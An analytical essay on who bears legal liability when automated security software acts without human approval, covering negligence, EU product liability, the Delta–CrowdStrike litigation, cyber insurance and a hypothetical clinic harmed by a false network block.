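*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for human control that offer a way to tell a responsible person from a scapegoat. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as keeping a hospital supplied. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew that others could rightly hold them responsible for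 its actions.

Before an organisation switches the software on, the tracing condition requires it to have someone who understands what the software can do and how it can go wrong, not just a name on a form. Nobody can acquire that understanding afterwards. A security chief who had read the error rates and set the limits would meet the condition, but an administrator who clicked "accept" without knowing that the product could block traffic would not, and neither would the overworked analyst. The condition doesn't require anyone to understand the calculation behind each block, since requiring that would rule out most machine learning.

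### Liability without a decision at the moment of harm

Morley thinks liability law is one of the areas where the rules assume a human decision, but courts and tribunals have already handled wrong actions that nobody approved. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$800 because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law.

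Negligence means failing to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused the harm. In an American case of 1947, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The court held its owner partly responsible because the attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to leave out a precaution if:

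**cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm**

Under the formula, someone can be at fault even if nobody made a decision when the harm occurred. In the barge case, the fault was having nobody on board to make one.

A company can also be careless by failing to adopt a precaution. In 1932 Hand's court held tug owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them at the time. A company whose network goes down because it refused a cheap and reliable automated response might face a similar argument.

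An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. If an analyst carelessly cuts off a customer, the customer can sue the company without showing that its managers were at fault. Software is not an employee and can't be careless in the legal sense, so if it makes the same mistake, the customer has to show that a person's carelessness led to it. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed removing this difference by making companies liable for autonomous technology as they are for the human helpers it replaces, but this has not become a general rule.

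Under product liability law, a maker can be liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's 2024 directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The maker can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduced. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a company's lost sales. One false block wouldn't prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a detector never to be wrong.

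Between companies, the contract usually matters most. A lawyer told ASIS International that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind. So a customer that proves the vendor was at fault may still recover only a small part of its loss.

### Delta against CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines is testing such a cap in its suit over CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024. The suit raises the same legal questions as a false block would, because nobody at either company decided to stop Delta's computers. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights. Stempel reports that Delta puts the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel.

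Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence. In Georgia, gross negligence means failing to take even slight care. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025) reports the judge's point that a test on one computer would have revealed the error. This is still Delta's allegation, but if Delta proves it, the fault occurred before the update went out.

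Delta's computer trespass claim also survived. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent, so the court may have to decide how much authority a customer gives a vendor by accepting its software. The judge narrowed the fraud claim. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta withdrew its product-liability claim, but Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the judge threw it out.

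CrowdStrike argued that Delta was trying to get around the contract. Its main defence, according to NBC Philadelphia, was the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from suing in negligence for purely financial losses. The judge let the main claims continue, but Transportation Today notes that a Georgia court can dismiss a case this early only if it is certain that no claim could succeed. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", which would be less than 2 per cent of Delta's net loss.

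When CrowdStrike published its accounts for the quarter to 30 April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage before trial when each side obtains evidence from the other. Courts have dismissed the shareholders' suits. After insurance, the incident cost the company $60.1 million in the first financial year and $117.7 million in the second, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and $18.1 million in the quarter to April. CrowdStrike has also offered some customers small settlements, which its insurers cover in full.

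The passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it unsuccessfully for costs such as hotels, new flights and missed work. According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025), a federal court in Texas ruled in June 2025 that their claims were blocked by the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airline services. The article quotes the court's view that suing the software company instead of the airline made no difference. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons (*Del Rio v. CrowdStrike*, 2026).

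Passengers have done better against Delta. The US transport department classed the cancellations as "controllable", which put the responsibility on the airline, according to the encyclopedia article *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. A federal judge let some passengers' claims go ahead, including one under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights that Jones notes doesn't require passengers to prove negligence. Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* that in January the court also allowed some claims it had previously dismissed.

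Delta may therefore owe its passengers compensation for CrowdStrike's mistake and be unable to recover most of its own loss. A company that lets a vendor's software act alone will probably be in the same position, because it answers to its customers for what the software does, while the contract may protect the vendor.

### What cyber insurers pay for

Insurance could fill part of that gap. Liability insurance exists largely to pay for negligence, and cover for a company's own lost income often doesn't depend on anyone's fault. Payment depends on whether the event fits the policy's wording and how much loss it caused. In an article for NullRabbit Labs, Morley extends his claim to insurers, who he thinks assume that a human was either diligent or negligent, but he is mostly wrong about this.

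In two airline insurance disputes, the reported arguments are about causes and amounts, not about who approved what. Southwest claimed for a computer failure in 2016 that disrupted about 475,000 customers' travel. Its insurer Liberty had to contribute only if the losses passed $50 million, and denied that they did. In January 2026 a Texas court read the policy's "but for" test of causation broadly, in Southwest's favour, according to Crowell & Moring. United is claiming for the CrowdStrike outage. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that the insurer says third parties have already compensated the airline in full.

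Insurers care about what people did before the incident. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics company, because the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. A company that tells its insurer that people approve every isolation, and then switches on automatic isolation, could lose its policy in the same way.

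Neither airline's claim involved a false block, and insurance might not cover one. Many policies pay for a security breach, but a false alarm is not a breach. Many also pay for an unplanned system failure, but an insurer could argue that software did not fail if it isolated a server exactly as configured. Some policies cover a voluntary shutdown to limit an attack. If such a policy requires a named officer to order the shutdown, Morley would be right about it, and an automated response might not qualify. Cover for lost income also commonly starts only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, so a one-hour isolation would rarely lead to a payment.

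Vendors' warranties have a similar bias. CrowdStrike offers customers of its managed service a limited warranty that covers certain breach costs. A vendor that pays when its software misses an attack, but not when it blocks legitimate activity, has a financial reason to make the software too aggressive.

### A clinic loses its supplier for an hour

Suppose that in 2027 a clinic in Ireland treats arthritis patients with infusions that a supplier prepares for each order. The clinic orders by computer, and the supplier needs each order by ten o'clock to deliver the same day. A security provider runs the clinic's detection software, which comes from a separate vendor. The clinic's director has approved a policy that lets the software block any outside connection for up to one hour if the connection departs sharply from normal.

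At 9.15 one morning, the supplier moves its ordering system to new servers. The software detects an unknown machine using the supplier's account to request patient files in an unfamiliar format. The activity matches no signature or playbook, but could be a new kind of attack through a trusted partner. About 60 per cent of similar past alarms were right, so the software blocks the connection. The block expires at 10.15, after the deadline for orders.

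The clinic sends eight patients home, which costs it €6,000 in lost fees and overtime. The supplier loses €4,000 in sales. One patient, whose treatment was already overdue, becomes seriously ill and spends four nights in hospital. A court might value that harm at €30,000.

Letting the software act was probably right, even though the block was a mistake. The false block cost €40,000 in total. If a real thief could have taken patient records while the clinic waited for approval, causing €500,000 in damages, blocking was worthwhile when the probability of a real theft was above about 7 per cent (40,000 ÷ 540,000). The director, who read the error rates and set a one-hour limit, therefore deserves little blame for permitting the block.

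The lack of a backup is harder to excuse. Suppose a backup arrangement to order by telephone would have cost €300 a year, and the clinic could expect a block like this once in ten years. The expected harm is €4,000 a year (10 per cent of €40,000), far more than €300, so going without the backup was careless under Hand's formula.

Staff may prefer to blame the nurse who saw a connection error at 9.40 and didn't telephone the supplier. If the clinic had trained her to call, some blame is fair, and the clinic, as her employer, is liable for her mistake. If nobody had told her that the software could cut off a supplier, she is the moral crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

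Whatever the cause, the clinic owes all eight patients a truthful explanation and a new appointment, because they relied on the clinic and did not deal with the other parties. Who owes money depends on what the records show.

| Finding | Record that would settle it | Who then owes what |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier gave no notice of the move, though its contract required it | the supplier's emails and the contract | the supplier bears its own loss and owes the clinic damages, within the contract's limits |
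| The provider received notice but did not update the software | the provider's calendar of planned changes | the provider owes the clinic damages, up to any cap |
| An untested update made the software too sensitive | the vendor's version history and test reports | the vendor owes the clinic damages up to any cap, and perhaps the patient too |
| The software exceeded the approved policy | the signed policy, the settings and the software's log | whoever configured it, probably the provider, owes the clinic damages |
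| The clinic had no backup for orders | its written procedures and training records | the clinic owes the injured patient compensation |

More than one of these could be true, and a court would then divide the responsibility. If the provider was at fault and its contract caps damages at a year's fees of €5,000, the clinic bears at least €1,000 of its €6,000 loss. It may bear all of it if the contract excludes lost income. The clinic's cyber insurer will probably pay nothing for a one-hour interruption. The supplier can claim its €4,000 in lost sales from the clinic only if the clinic had promised to buy a minimum amount, since negligence law seldom covers such losses.

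The vendor's cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Under the Irish law that implements the EU directive, she could sue the vendor without proving carelessness, but she would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect led to the missed order and so to her illness. If the vendor refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to, the court must presume that the software was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise.

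In a dispute like this, Kang and colleagues would compare each party's duties with the evidence it kept, as they did for the false ransomware alarm. For each command, the software's log should record the confidence score and the versions of the model and policy used. Yazdinejad and colleagues say that outsiders should be able to verify the records. This matters here because the provider keeps the log and may be at fault.

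Kang and colleagues treat the evidence as sufficient if at least 95 per cent of the required records are available. If 20 records were required, a clinic would pass with 19, even if the missing one was the supplier's notice. A clinic would do better to decide in advance which few records are essential and keep its own copies of them.

The records might also show that everyone took reasonable care. The supplier gave notice, the provider entered it, the vendor had tested the software, and a nurse telephoned at 9.40 but found the line engaged until after ten. The patient would then probably lose a negligence claim, and she might have no product claim either if the software was as safe as people could reasonably expect. Legislators can still choose to compensate her. New Zealand's public accident scheme, for example, pays for many injuries from medical treatment without proof of fault.
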